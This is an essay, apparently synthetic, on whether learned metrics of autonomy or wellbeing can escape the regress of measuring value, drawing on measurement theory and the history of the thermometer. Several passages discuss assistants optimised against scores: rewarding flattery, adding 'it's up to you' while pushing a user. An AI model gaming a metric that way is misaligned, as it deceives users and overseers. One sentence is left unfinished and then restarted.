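# Can a learned metric of autonomy or wellbeing avoid the problem of measuring value?

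## Values, measures and learned metrics

Autonomy, freedom and wellbeing have no natural unit, but companies, governments and researchers often want to know how much of them people have, and whether a new technology increases or reduces them. They usually use a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for the value, as income often does for wellbeing. With machine learning, a developer can build a proxy without writing a formula by hand, by collecting examples, asking people to label them, and fitting a model that reproduces the labels. This model is called a learned metric. The target value is the value the metric should track, as distinct from the metric's output.

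Suppose a company wants its AI assistant, which gives advice to the public, to respect users' autonomy. It proposes to train a second model that reads a finished conversation and returns an "autonomy score" from 0 to 100. If a nurse asks whether to leave her ward for a teaching job, the assistant could help her work out what she wants from her work, or it could simply tell her to take the job. The company would want the first response to score higher.

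Similar scores already exist. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) rated 25 AI assistants on six behaviours that support human agency, including asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. A language model read each reply and deducted points from a starting score of ten, following a written rubric. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) applied 809 metrics to 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. On the metrics for agency and purpose, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 56.0% of conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 43.9%. Both projects used a language model to apply written criteria, whereas the company would fit its score to labelled examples, but the two approaches raise much the same questions about measurement. We can't say whether 56.0%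 is a poor result until we know what the number measures.

### What measurement requires

In *A Theory of Measurement*, Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) break measurement into three requirements. Characterisation defines what falls under the concept. Representation supplies a scale, a set of categories or a table whose structure suits the concept. Procedures are the rules for measuring a particular case. For the autonomy score, characterisation includes deciding whether an assistant undermines the nurse's autonomy by giving a frank opinion when she asks for one. Representation includes deciding whether autonomy comes in amounts that a scale from 0 to 100 can express. The procedure consists of the second model and the rules about which conversations it reads.

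Some concepts, such as a mortality rate, have a definition that settles every case. Bradburn and colleagues use the term "Ballung concepts" for everyday concepts with many aspects, unclear boundaries and often no feature shared by every case. Their examples include poverty and health, and autonomy seems to be another. A researcher can represent a Ballung concept by keeping one aspect and dropping the rest, reporting a table of indicators, or weighting the indicators into a single index. An index always settles how two cases compare, which a table often doesn't, but someone has to choose the weights, and that choice may be close to arbitrary.

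In HumanAgencyBench, Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest of any developer's on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1% against 56.2% for Meta's. That test gave the simulated user an eccentric value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and checked whether the assistant respected it or steered the user towards money instead. Anyone combining these results into a single autonomy score would have to decide how much of one behaviour makes up for a shortage of another.

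Characterisation, representation and procedure must also fit one another. The Hamilton scale, a questionnaire for the severity of depression, gives up to four points for suicidality and up to six for insomnia. Bradburn and colleagues cite the philosopher Jacob Stegenga's observation that a drug could improve patients' scores just by making them sleep better and fidget less, which a sedative would also do. An autonomy score that gave more points for clarifying questions than it deducted for pressure would have the same fault.

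### Order and amount

An ordinal scale conveys only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by hardness, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Celsius is an interval scale, with equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. Kilograms form a ratio scale, with equal steps and a true zero. Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal, meaning they express amounts as well as order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that when people rate their agreement with a questionnaire statement from 1 to 7, moving from 5 to 6 may not be as large a change of opinion as moving from 6 to 7.

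This matters when the company takes an average. Suppose labellers grade each conversation 1 if the assistant undermined the user's autonomy, 2 if it made no difference, and 3 if it supported it. Assistant P has two conversations, both graded 2. Assistant Q has one graded 1 and one graded 3. Both average 2. But an ordinal scale permits any renumbering that keeps the order. If the grades are numbered 1, 2 and 10, Q averages 5.5 and P averages 2. If they are numbered 1, 9 and 10, Q still averages 5.5 but P averages 9. The company cannot rank the two assistants until it knows how the harm of undermining autonomy compares with the benefit of supporting it, and the grades do not contain that information.

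The same gap appears when developers train assistants on human preferences. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model B gives the better answer on two of them, each time by a margin worth 0.2, while model A corrects a dangerous medical error worth 100 on the third, so counting wins picks B. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only judgments of the form "this answer is better than that one" can pick the most preferred model in every case. They propose asking people what they would pay for the better answer, and they collected more than 25,000 such judgments. Money has equal steps, but using it to measure value assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the person. These labellers also named prices without paying them.

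Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, distinguish comparing people's levels of wellbeing (who is better off?) from comparing differences (does one person gain more than another loses?). A new version of the assistant might help the nurse think but leave another user feeling abandoned with a hard choice. To decide whether to release it, the company has to compare the size of the nurse's gain with the size of the other user's loss, which it can't do just by ranking the two by how well they are doing.

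### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeated readings agree, and valid if they reflect the concept it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, describes both and distinguishes random error, which scatters readings, from systematic error, which shifts them in the same direction each time.

A score can have one of the two properties and entirely lack the other. Suppose the company's score has come to depend on deferential phrases such as "it's up to you", and that someone somehow knows how much each of four conversations truly supported the user's autonomy.

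| What the assistant did | True value | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked what mattered to the nurse and set out both jobs | 90 | 55 | 54 |
| Gave facts about both jobs and stopped | 70 | 40 | 41 |
| Picked a job and explained why | 40 | 62 | 62 |
| Pushed one job hard, adding "it's up to you" each time | 10 | 91 | 90 |

No reading moves by more than a point, so the score is very reliable, but it ranks the worst conversation highest. Averaging a thousand readings would remove the one-point variation but not the difference between the score and the true value. In practice, nobody has the column of true values.

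Something similar happens with real AI judges. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven of them assess whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The researchers made some edits that should change the verdict and some that should not, with human annotators deciding which were which. With the judges set to a comparable level of steadiness, their verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the edits that should not change them, but changed under only 31.9% of those that should. Chen and colleagues compare this to a thermometer welded to one reading, which is perfectly steady. The figures don't carry over to autonomy because the task was scientific overclaiming, but the design would. One could rewrite a conversation so that the assistant now pressures the nurse, and check whether the score falls.

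A better judge does not always help. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that set out to count the falsehoods asserted by AI agents working in a team. The judge was asked whether a statement was incompatible with the facts, so it counted an agent that reported a teammate's mistake as having made one. Three capable judges reproduced the error when scored in the original way, because the fault lay in the question.

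The evidence that existing measures of agency are reliable is much firmer than the evidence that they are valid. When Sturgeon and colleagues reworded the introduction to their rubric, the scores agreed at 0.911, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They also recruited 468 people to rate 900 of the replies. A single rater agreed with the average of the others at only 0.320, while the AI judge agreed with the human average at 0.583. Sturgeon and colleagues take this as support for the judge, but they decline to treat the human ratings as the truth about agency. That seems right, and it leaves open whether the judge's scores measure agency.

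ImpactBench has stronger support from human raters. Three repeated judgments were unanimous in 82.5% of sampled cases, and the majority of expert raters agreed with the judge in 83.3%. Those experts were checking whether the judge had correctly identified a behaviour, such as inviting the user to weigh the options. Their agreement can't establish that the behaviour amounts to supporting someone's agency, which is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is meant to measure.

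### Four values that come apart

A score meant to measure autonomy can also be a valid measure of something else, because autonomy is closely related to freedom, power and wellbeing. Autonomy is governing oneself by values and desires that are one's own. Freedom here means the options open to a person. Power is the ability to bring things about. Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person living it.

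The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) discusses addicted smokers, who may run the rest of their lives as they see fit but be helpless in this one activity. Such a smoker can have nicotine patches and nobody stopping her from quitting, yet still smoke from a craving she wishes she did not have. She is free to quit but lacks autonomy over her smoking. (Some philosophers also count inner compulsion as a constraint on freedom, and would call her less free.) A tenant who can choose among thirty flats but can do nothing about the rent has freedom but little power. A president whose adviser feeds him false reports can still move armies, so he has great power, but he has little autonomy because his decisions serve the adviser's ends. A small child with sensible parents may have wellbeing without autonomy, since she can be doing very well while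 governing almost nothing in her own life.

Working definitions tend to mix these. Sturgeon and colleagues define human agency as the capacity to "willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment", where "willfully" suggests autonomy and "shape" suggests power. Their rubric also deducts points from an assistant that agrees to be a user's companion, on the grounds that such relationships create dependence. A user who has thought it over and wants a companion might say that refusing her fails to respect her autonomy, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that people could dispute this criterion.

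Philosophers commonly sort theories of wellbeing into three families, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains. The standard version of this division comes from Derek Parfit. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes and criticises his definitions. Hedonist theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that it is happy or pleasant. Desire-based theories hold that it goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

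Each family leads to a different measure. In an interview summarised in Hear This Idea's *Anna Alexandrova on Measuring Well-Being and Alternatives to Technocracy*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova says economists turned to income because it lets people satisfy more preferences, while some psychologists turned to mood reports collected at random moments. A user who spends happy evenings chatting to the assistant but makes no progress on her plan to retrain as a teacher would score well on the mood reports and badly on any measure of whether she is getting what she wants.

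### How a metric is learned

To build its score, the company might start with 10,000 past conversations as examples. It writes instructions for labellers, who read each conversation and give it a number for how far the assistant respected the user's autonomy. These labels are the metric's reference standard, because the company trains the metric on them and checks it against them.

The company then fits the model to 8,000 of the conversations and sets the other 2,000 aside. The model's scores are more or less useless at first, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers a little at a time to shrink the gap between scores and labels. A common measure of this gap is the average squared error. If the labels for three conversations are 80, 50 and 20 and the model returns 70, 55 and 20, the squared errors are 100, 25 and 0, and the average is about 42. After training, the company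 tests the model on the 2,000 conversations it set aside. A low error on these means the model has learned a pattern that carries over to new conversations, instead of memorising the ones it was trained on.

Developers of AI assistants often collect comparisons instead of numbers. Labellers choose between two answers, and a reward model, which is a learned metric of answer quality, gives each answer a score. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, turns the gap *d* between two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer, 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance and a gap of 3 to 95%. The reward model is fitted to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Whitfill and Slocum fitted one model to choices and another to stated prices, then tested both on prices they had held back. The model trained on prices had an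 error 56% smaller. Prices therefore carry information that choices lack, at least for predicting other prices, but the test doesn't show whether a stated price is a good measure of an answer's worth.

That limit applies to every held-out test. Suppose the company's labellers, without noticing, add 20 points to a conversation's score whenever the assistant writes "it's up to you". The held-out labels contain the same bonus, so a model that learns the labellers' habits perfectly will have a test error of zero while overrating every such conversation by 20 points.

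Chen and colleagues found signs of this in five public sets of labels for judging AI answers. A simple predictor that used only surface features, such as length, matched between 55% and 67% of the labels. Random guessing between two answers would match about half, so 55% is unremarkable, but 67% means that a model could reach a fair part of its apparent accuracy without assessing quality. A low test error therefore shows only that a model agrees with the labels, and the regress objection starts from the question of why we should trust them.

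### Monitoring and optimising

The company could use its finished score to monitor the assistant by running it over last week's conversations, looking at the trend, and having someone read the worst cases. The score would then play no part in producing the assistant's replies, so its mistakes wouldn't affect them. The company could also use the score to optimise the assistant, by training it to produce conversations that score well. Training would then reinforce whatever raises the score, and a stray "it's up to you" raises it just as real respect for the nurse's judgment does. As a result, a validity check carried out on last week's conversations may no longer hold for next month's.

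Whitfill and Slocum cite several studies in which preference-based metrics rewarded longer answers, polished style and flattery. Sturgeon and colleagues say outright that developers should not use their scores as optimisation targets. Developers can easily do this by accident, because selecting outputs by score is optimisation even without retraining. For example, the assistant is optimising for autonomy scores if it drafts sixteen replies and sends the nurse the one that scores highest.

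## The regress objection, premise by premise

Suppose the company has trained its autonomy score, and a sceptical colleague asks how anyone knows that it tracks autonomy. The company points to its labels. The colleague asks the same about the labels, and the company points to its instructions for labellers, which a panel of ethicists wrote. The colleague then asks about the panel. The regress objection turns this exchange into a general argument:

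1. A metric of a value is useful only if its readings vary with the value.
2. Nobody can know that they do, or train a model so that they do, without comparing the readings with a reference standard.
3. The reference standard is either direct access to the value or another measure of it.
4. Anyone with direct access to the value has no need of the metric.
5. Anyone who relies on another measure has to ask whether that measure varies with the value, which is where they started.

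The conclusion is that a learned metric moves the problem of measuring a value somewhere else without solving it.

A version of the regress objection comes up in online discussions of AI. A developer wants an assistant to protect people's freedom without taking a view on how they should live, so the assistant is meant to keep their options open. But a choice between two identical paperclips doesn't deserve the protection that a choice of career does, so the developer says the assistant should protect "meaningful free choice". Somebody then has to judge which choices are meaningful, which is the kind of judgement the developer had hoped to avoid.

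### Older forms of the argument

The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE, made a similar argument about truth, known as the problem of the criterion. Philosophers of the time disagreed about whether there was any criterion, or standard, for telling true from false. In a passage that Sankey (2011) quotes in *Epistemic relativism and the problem of the criterion*, Sextus points out that to settle the dispute they would need an accepted criterion, which they couldn't have until the dispute was settled.

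Anyone who tries to justify a criterion ends up with an infinite regress, a circle or an arbitrary stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) explains why these are the only three outcomes. A chain of reasons either goes on for ever or stops, and if it stops, it stops either at the claim it began with or at an unsupported claim. The company could appoint a second panel to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on, which is an infinite regress. It could dismiss labellers who disagree with the score and then cite the remaining labels as evidence for the score, which is a circle. Or it could declare the first panel's view final, which is an arbitrary stop.

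Sextus also has an analogy that fits proxies well. Someone who has seen a picture of Socrates but never met him can't tell whether the picture is a good likeness. A second picture would help only if she had some reason to trust it.

The philosopher of science Hasok Chang found the same difficulty in the history of the thermometer, and calls it the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means law-like). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, gives it in four steps. We want to measure a quantity *X*, such as temperature. We can't observe *X* directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, *Y*, such as the height of a liquid in a tube. The inference needs a law, *X* = *f*(*Y*). But to test *f* we would need to know the values of both *X* and *Y*, and we don't know *X*. The choice of *f* affects the result. Thermometers filled with mercury,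 alcohol and water disagree even when all three are set to read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

In the company's case, *Y* is the text of a conversation and *X* is how far the assistant respected the user's autonomy. Machine learning may look like a way of discovering *f*, but the company fits its model to labels, *L*, and never to *X*. The error that matters therefore has two parts:

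*X* − *f*(*Y*) = (*X* − *L*) + (*L* − *f*(*Y*))

More training data of the same kind can bring the model closer to the labels, but it can't correct the labels' own errors in measuring the true value, such as the labellers' 20-point bonus for "it's up to you". *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* argues similarly that, in psychological measurement, empirical means alone can't determine the function that links a concept to the observations.

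The argument so far assumes that we know what *X* is and lack only the function. The coordination problem is worse because it also puts the concept of *X* in doubt. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal 2013) uses mass as an example. Physicists need reliable measurements of mass to test a theory of mass, but to judge whether those measurements are reliable, they already need some theory of how mass relates to force and motion. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen says that the questions of what counts as a measurement of *X* and what *X* is cannot be answered independently of each other.

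In *Well-Being Coherentism*, Hersch finds the same circle in research on wellbeing. Philosophers tend to pick a theory of wellbeing first and leave measurement for others to do later, while social scientists tend to refine their questionnaires and avoid the theory. Hersch argues that both groups ignore the circle because each assumes it can do its part without the other.

### Four questions inside one objection

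The objection is hard to assess as it stands because "measuring a value" covers four tasks. Specification means saying what the value is. Validation means checking whether the metric's readings track it. Weighting means working out how to compare and combine amounts of it. Stability means checking whether the readings still track the value once people use the metric. A sceptic can raise the objection against any of these tasks, but it takes a different form each time.

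Specification leads to a regress of definitions. If autonomy means governing oneself by values that are one's own, the sceptic asks what makes a value one's own. If the answer is that the person would endorse it on reflection, the sceptic asks what kind of reflection counts. Theories of autonomy contain their own regress at this point. Collecting more conversations won't help, because somebody has to decide what to look for in them.

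Validation produces the circle that Tal and Hersch describe, and it is separate from specification. Hersch illustrates the difference with the surveys economists and psychologists often use to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. One researcher may defend these surveys because they think wellbeing consists of mental states. Another, following a suggestion by Erik Angner, may think wellbeing consists of getting what one prefers, and treat the same answers as imperfect, indirect evidence of that. The two could agree on every survey question without agreeing on what the survey measures.

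Weighting the scores requires an exchange rate between them. Suppose assistant A scores 90 for asking what the user wants and 40 for refraining from pressure, while assistant B scores 60 on both. A wins 65 to 60 with equal weights, but B wins 60 to about 57 if refraining from pressure counts double. The sceptic asks what makes one set of weights correct. The company can survey a thousand people to learn the average person's exchange rate, but it must still decide whether to adopt that rate. Looking for the correct rate with a better instrument makes sense only if one already believes that such a rate exists.

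Stability is the mildest case. After validating its score on this month's conversations, the company has to validate it again whenever it releases a new assistant or gains a million teenage users. Like servicing a lift, this never ends, but the company resolves one question with each check and needs another only because something has changed. An endless series of checks is an objection to a metric only if the company can't afford them or has no standard to check against.

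### Do the premises hold?

The requirement that readings vary with the value is mostly right, but a score has to vary with autonomy only over the range where the company will rely on it. For example, a score that doesn't distinguish good conversations from excellent ones, but reliably drops when an assistant bullies someone, would be useful for choosing which conversations a person should read.

Premise 2, the demand for a reference standard, is more contentious. People trust their eyesight without first proving that it is reliable, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, many contemporary theories of knowledge allow a source to give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable. But this makes knowledge too easy to get. The company could run its score on a conversation, get 90, conclude that the conversation respected autonomy, and note that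 the score was right. After a thousand conversations, the score would have a perfect record. If we rule this out by requiring the company to know that the score is reliable before using it, the problem of the criterion returns.

It still seems reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a product to ask for some independent check, and evaluators of AI systems do ask for one. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) criticises the habit of treating a benchmark's own score, an AI judge's verdict and a check of the agent's recorded actions as interchangeable proxies for "success". Testing whether they are interchangeable requires, among other things, human grades defined without reference to any of the three, with separate grades for whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy and whether it made the right decision about committing to an action.

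Premise 3 allows only two options, direct access or another measure, and ordinary judgement about cases fits neither very well. If an assistant tells a frightened user that she would be a fool to wait, a labeller can see that something is wrong without using another measure. Labellers have access to some clear cases, though that access is fallible. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm used the name particularism for starting from such cases and working out the criterion from them, and methodism for starting from a criterion and using it to sort the cases. A company that fits a model to labelled conversations is roughly a particularist, while the rubric-based scores of Sturgeon and colleagues are closer to methodism.

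Chisholm thought that both approaches beg the question, since each starts from an assumption it can't support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* explains that he said the same of the sceptic, who assumes that we can't know any cases until we have a criterion, or have a criterion until we know some cases. The regress objection has the same weakness, because it assumes that uncertified labellers know nothing about any case. The encyclopedia also describes reflective equilibrium, which avoids the choice between cases and criteria by revising each in light of the other until they fit together. A company does something like this when a strange score leads it to reread a conversation and then change the label or the instructions.

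#### Expensive access and cheap metrics

Premise 4 is that anyone with direct access to the value doesn't need a metric. But a metric can be useful when direct access is slow or expensive. A hospital with a slow, accurate test for a disease may still want a quick one, which it checks against the slow one now and then.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, designed a method for this situation. A cheap AI judge scores every answer, and an expensive standard, called the oracle, grades a small share of them. They fit a curve that predicts oracle grades from judge scores, constrained so that a higher score never predicts a lower grade. For each new AI system, they have the oracle grade a small fresh sample and test whether the average gap between grade and prediction is zero. If it isn't, they refit the curve or decline to say how good that system is.

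Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts and five systems, with an oracle that cost 16 times as much as the judge. With oracle grades for 5% of the sample, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost of using the oracle throughout. Most of the saving comes from using one curve for all five systems. If one judge grade costs 1 unit, grading every answer with the oracle would cost 80 units per prompt, whereas running the judge on all five systems and the oracle on 5% of one system's answers costs 5.8. Without calibration, ordinary 95% confidence intervals around the judge's scores contained the true figure in none of 50 runs. Their test also detected that the curve had overrated a deliberately unhelpful system.

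That seems enough to reject premise 4. However, the oracle in this experiment was GPT-5, so "the right order" means the order GPT-5 would have chosen, and premise 5 applies to GPT-5 as much as to the judge. It's also unclear what the oracle for autonomy would be. The company might interview the nurse for two hours a year later and ask whether the decision had been her own. The company would learn more from this than from a label, but by then she may have talked herself into liking the job that the assistant pushed on her. An expensive measure is often the best available substitute for direct access.

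#### Measures that support one another

Imperfect measures can provide evidence about one another, sometimes a surprising amount. This is a problem for premise 5, which assumes that each measure must be checked against a better one.

Under some assumptions, the company can work out how accurate its checks are without knowing the correct answer in any case. Suppose it has three yes-or-no checks on whether a decision was the user's own: a labeller's verdict, the user's answer a month later, and a friend's opinion. Assume that they make their mistakes independently, that each has the same error rate on yes cases and no cases, and that each does better than guessing. If two checks are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). If *q* = 2*p* − 1 for each check, then twice the agreement rate,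 minus one, equals *q*₁*q*₂. Three checks make three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. If every pair agrees 68% of the time, each product is 0.36, each *q* is 0.6, and each check is right 80% of the time.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the labeller, the user and the friend all judge a polite assistant more favourably, their mistakes are no longer independent. The same 68% agreement would also appear if all three were 80% accurate about politeness and their judgements were unrelated to autonomy. The equations show how well the checks track whatever they have in common, but the company can't use them to identify what that is.

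This has already come up in machine learning. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a procedure for producing labels without outside supervision. A language model labels a set of examples and corrects any labels that contradict each other. It then trains on part of the set, relabels the rest, corrects the contradictions again, and repeats. The aim is for each label to be predictable from the others. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested what methods without reliable labels pick up when the data contain more than one pattern. When the task was to label political statements for factual correctness, all but one kind of method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. When the task was to label online comments for sexual explicitness, the methods, again with one exception,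 tracked general toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness or better. These methods found whichever feature stood out most, and in conversations with an assistant, I would expect tone to stand out more than respect for autonomy.

Premise 5 is therefore too strong. A second measure also needs to be validated, but it adds evidence that the first measure lacked. Physicists developed reliable thermometers by comparing ones they couldn't yet trust. We can't tell from the measures' agreement which value they track, so comparing them helps much more with validating a measure than with specifying what it should measure.

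#### Moving a problem can make it easier

Even if all five premises held, the conclusion would be less damaging than it sounds, because moving a measurement problem can make it easier to solve. In an old Chinese story, a boy called Cao Chong weighs an elephant by leading it onto a boat, marking the waterline, and then loading the empty boat with stones until it sinks to the same mark. This moves the problem from the elephant to the stones, which he can weigh one at a time.

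The company might likewise replace a question about a million conversations with one about 500, which a panel can read slowly and argue over. Spreading the judgement across 10,000 hurried labels would be worse, because the labellers would be deciding what autonomy is without realising it.

### Would the argument forbid measuring length?

The five premises look just as plausible with "length" in place of "value". A tape measure is useful only if its readings vary with length. Its manufacturer checks it against a more accurate ruler, which somebody checked against a still more accurate one. At the end of the chain, we have to assume that a measuring rod keeps its length when we move it. Tal describes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's argument that nobody can verify this assumption, since an undetectable force might stretch or shrink every object equally as it moved. Reichenbach concluded that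 the assumption is a rule we adopt so that we can compare lengths, and that it is neither true nor false.

That stopping point is arbitrary, but carpenters work well with it, so a regress of standards can't by itself make measurement impossible. It is a mistake to require that every standard be fully justified before anyone uses it.

Autonomy may still be harder to measure than the length of a shelf. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that, unlike rulers, AI benchmarks measure abstract constructs for which no definite metric exists. Stopping the regress at an arbitrary point also does less harm for length, because a force that shrank everything equally would not change whether the shelf fits. But if one panel thinks an AI undermines its user's autonomy by acting as a companion, and another thinks it does so by refusing to, their scores may rank the same two assistants in opposite orders.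 Tal doubts that researchers can settle wellbeing questionnaires through the gradual refinement that worked for physical instruments, partly because ethical considerations bear on a questionnaire's validity.

The physicist Percy Bridgman avoided the regress more simply, by defining length as the result of the procedure for measuring it. This removes the gap between the reading and the quantity. But the procedure can then never be wrong, and strictly speaking a ruler and a light pulse measure two different quantities. If autonomy were defined as the score on a learned metric, and that metric rewarded the phrase "it's up to you", an assistant could make its users more autonomous by repeating it.

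### What would count as an escape

A metric would escape the objection in the strong sense if neither building it nor deciding what it measures required a value judgement. It would escape in the weak sense if it still required a value judgement, but one that was smaller than the original, explicit, and open to correction.

The prospects for a strong escape look poor. *Measuring the Machine* holds that

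*Measuring the Machine* (2026), which is about evaluating generative AI, states that "every validity claim is simultaneously a value claim about what matters". The point also applies to any metric of autonomy. A researcher can calculate how many options a person has, or how much her actions affect what happens next, without judging whether any of it is good. The researcher makes a value judgement when calling the result a measure of the freedom we ought to protect.

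A weak escape is a more realistic aim, and the company can check whether it has one. The judgement is smaller if a panel rules on 500 conversations and the score extends those rulings to the rest. It is explicit if the instructions state, for example, that a frank opinion doesn't count against the assistant when the user asked for one, so a critic can find that sentence and dispute it. It is correctable if the company says in advance what evidence would lead it to revise the judgement, such as a fifth of the users with high-scoring conversations reporting a year later that they had felt pushed.

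A metric can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The labellers' unnoticed bonus for "it's up to you" is a small judgement, but nobody wrote it down, so nobody is likely to correct it. Landesberg and Narayan's procedure is explicit and corrects the cheap judge whenever it drifts from GPT-5, but it has no step for correcting GPT-5.

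## Building a measure without a prior standard

Early thermometer makers had no list of correct temperatures to check their instruments against, so the regress objection fully applied to them. Yet they and their successors produced instruments that agree to within a fraction of a degree. Some philosophers think researchers could learn to measure wellbeing in much the same way. Knowing what the thermometer makers could rely on helps in judging how far this is likely to work.

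### From sensation to numbers

People first judged heat by touch. Nearly everyone ranks many things the same way by touch, such as hot soup as hotter than snow, but touch can be misleading. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then moves both to a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

A thermoscope shows which of two things is hotter, using a fluid that expands as it warms. It has no numbers, so its scale is ordinal. People had reason to trust it because it mostly agreed with touch. According to NYU's notes on Chang's book, a new standard has to agree with the old one well enough but may contradict it in places. Chang calls this constraint the principle of respect. For example, a bowl of lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water. The thermoscope's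 fluid stands at the same height wherever one dips it in the bowl, so we conclude that the hands were wrong.

A numbered temperature scale requires fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked thermometers by his own standards. Early proposals for fixed points included melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which someone could hold a hand still. A thermoscope, which has no numbered scale, can test such proposals. If its fluid stands at different heights in the cellars on different days, the cellars are not a fixed point.

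Boiling water was at first an unreliable fixed point for measuring temperature. When the Royal Society set up a committee on thermometers in 1776, even the best ones differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point, as Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026). Air pressure explained only part of this variation. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. The chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac later found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100.0°C in a metal one.

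The solution was to put the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. Steam stayed within a few tenths of a degree of 100°C even when the water below it was boiling at more than 105°C. This was partly luck, because steam can cool below that temperature without condensing if the air is free of dust, and air on earth nearly always contains some. Chang concludes that scientists have to manufacture good fixed points where none occur naturally.

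### Choosing a fluid

Fixed points still left the choice of fluid open, because different fluids give different readings in between. De Luc tried to choose by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, assuming the mixture's temperature would be halfway between the two. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, the mixture should have read 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same heat to warm by one degree whether it is cold or hot. The chemist John Dalton rejected this assumption, and physicists could not test it without a thermometer they already knew to be right.

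In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault reasoned that thermometers of a good type should at least give the same readings as each other, a property Chang calls comparability. He compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass, and NYU's notes reproduce his results. All figures are in degrees Celsius.

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
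|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

At the top of this range the two mercury thermometers differ by 6.5 degrees, so they can't both be right. When Regnault compared air thermometers filled at different densities, they never differed by more than about 0.3 degrees, and he decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C. His test gave him a reason to stop relying on mercury at high temperatures, though it didn't prove that air thermometers gave the true temperature. The test required no theory of heat, only the assumption that a thing has one temperature at a time.

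Regnault's air thermometer even relied on mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. This worked because the tubes held so little air that a small error hardly affected the result, and because the mercury thermometers were fairly accurate at the moderate temperatures there.

### Why the circle was not vicious

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists adopt an imperfect standard and use it to build a better one, which can then correct the first. Sometimes the new standard only adds to the old one, as when fixed points let scientists assign numbers to temperatures that thermoscopes could already rank. Sometimes it overrules the old one, as when a thermoscope corrects our sense of touch about the bowl of lukewarm water. Chang compares this to using his scratched glasses to see that they are scratched.

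Contrary to the regress objection, a measure can be more trustworthy than the standard used to check it. The thermoscope is an example. Touch has to be right often enough to show that the fluid responds to heat. After that, the thermoscope can be steadier than touch, which changes as a hand gets used to hot water. The reasoning would have been viciously circular if people had accepted the thermoscope only where it agreed with touch, because they could then never have used it to find mistakes in touch.

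Agreement between different kinds of instrument also supported their readings. To find the freezing point of mercury, the physicist Claude Pouillet used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which measures temperature electrically. All gave readings of about −40°C. A mistake about how alcohol shrinks in the cold would be unlikely to change the thermocouple's reading by the same amount.

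Chang warns that none of this is guaranteed to work. NYU's notes compare epistemic iteration to Newton's method, which solves an equation *f*(*x*) = 0 by repeatedly replacing a guess *x* with *x* − *f*(*x*)/*f*′(*x*), where *f*′(*x*) is the slope of the function at *x*. For *x*² − 2 = 0, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142, which is the square root of 2 to four decimal places. But for *x*³ − 2*x* + 2 = 0, a first guess of 0 leads to 1, which leads back to 0, so the guesses alternate forever without reaching a solution.

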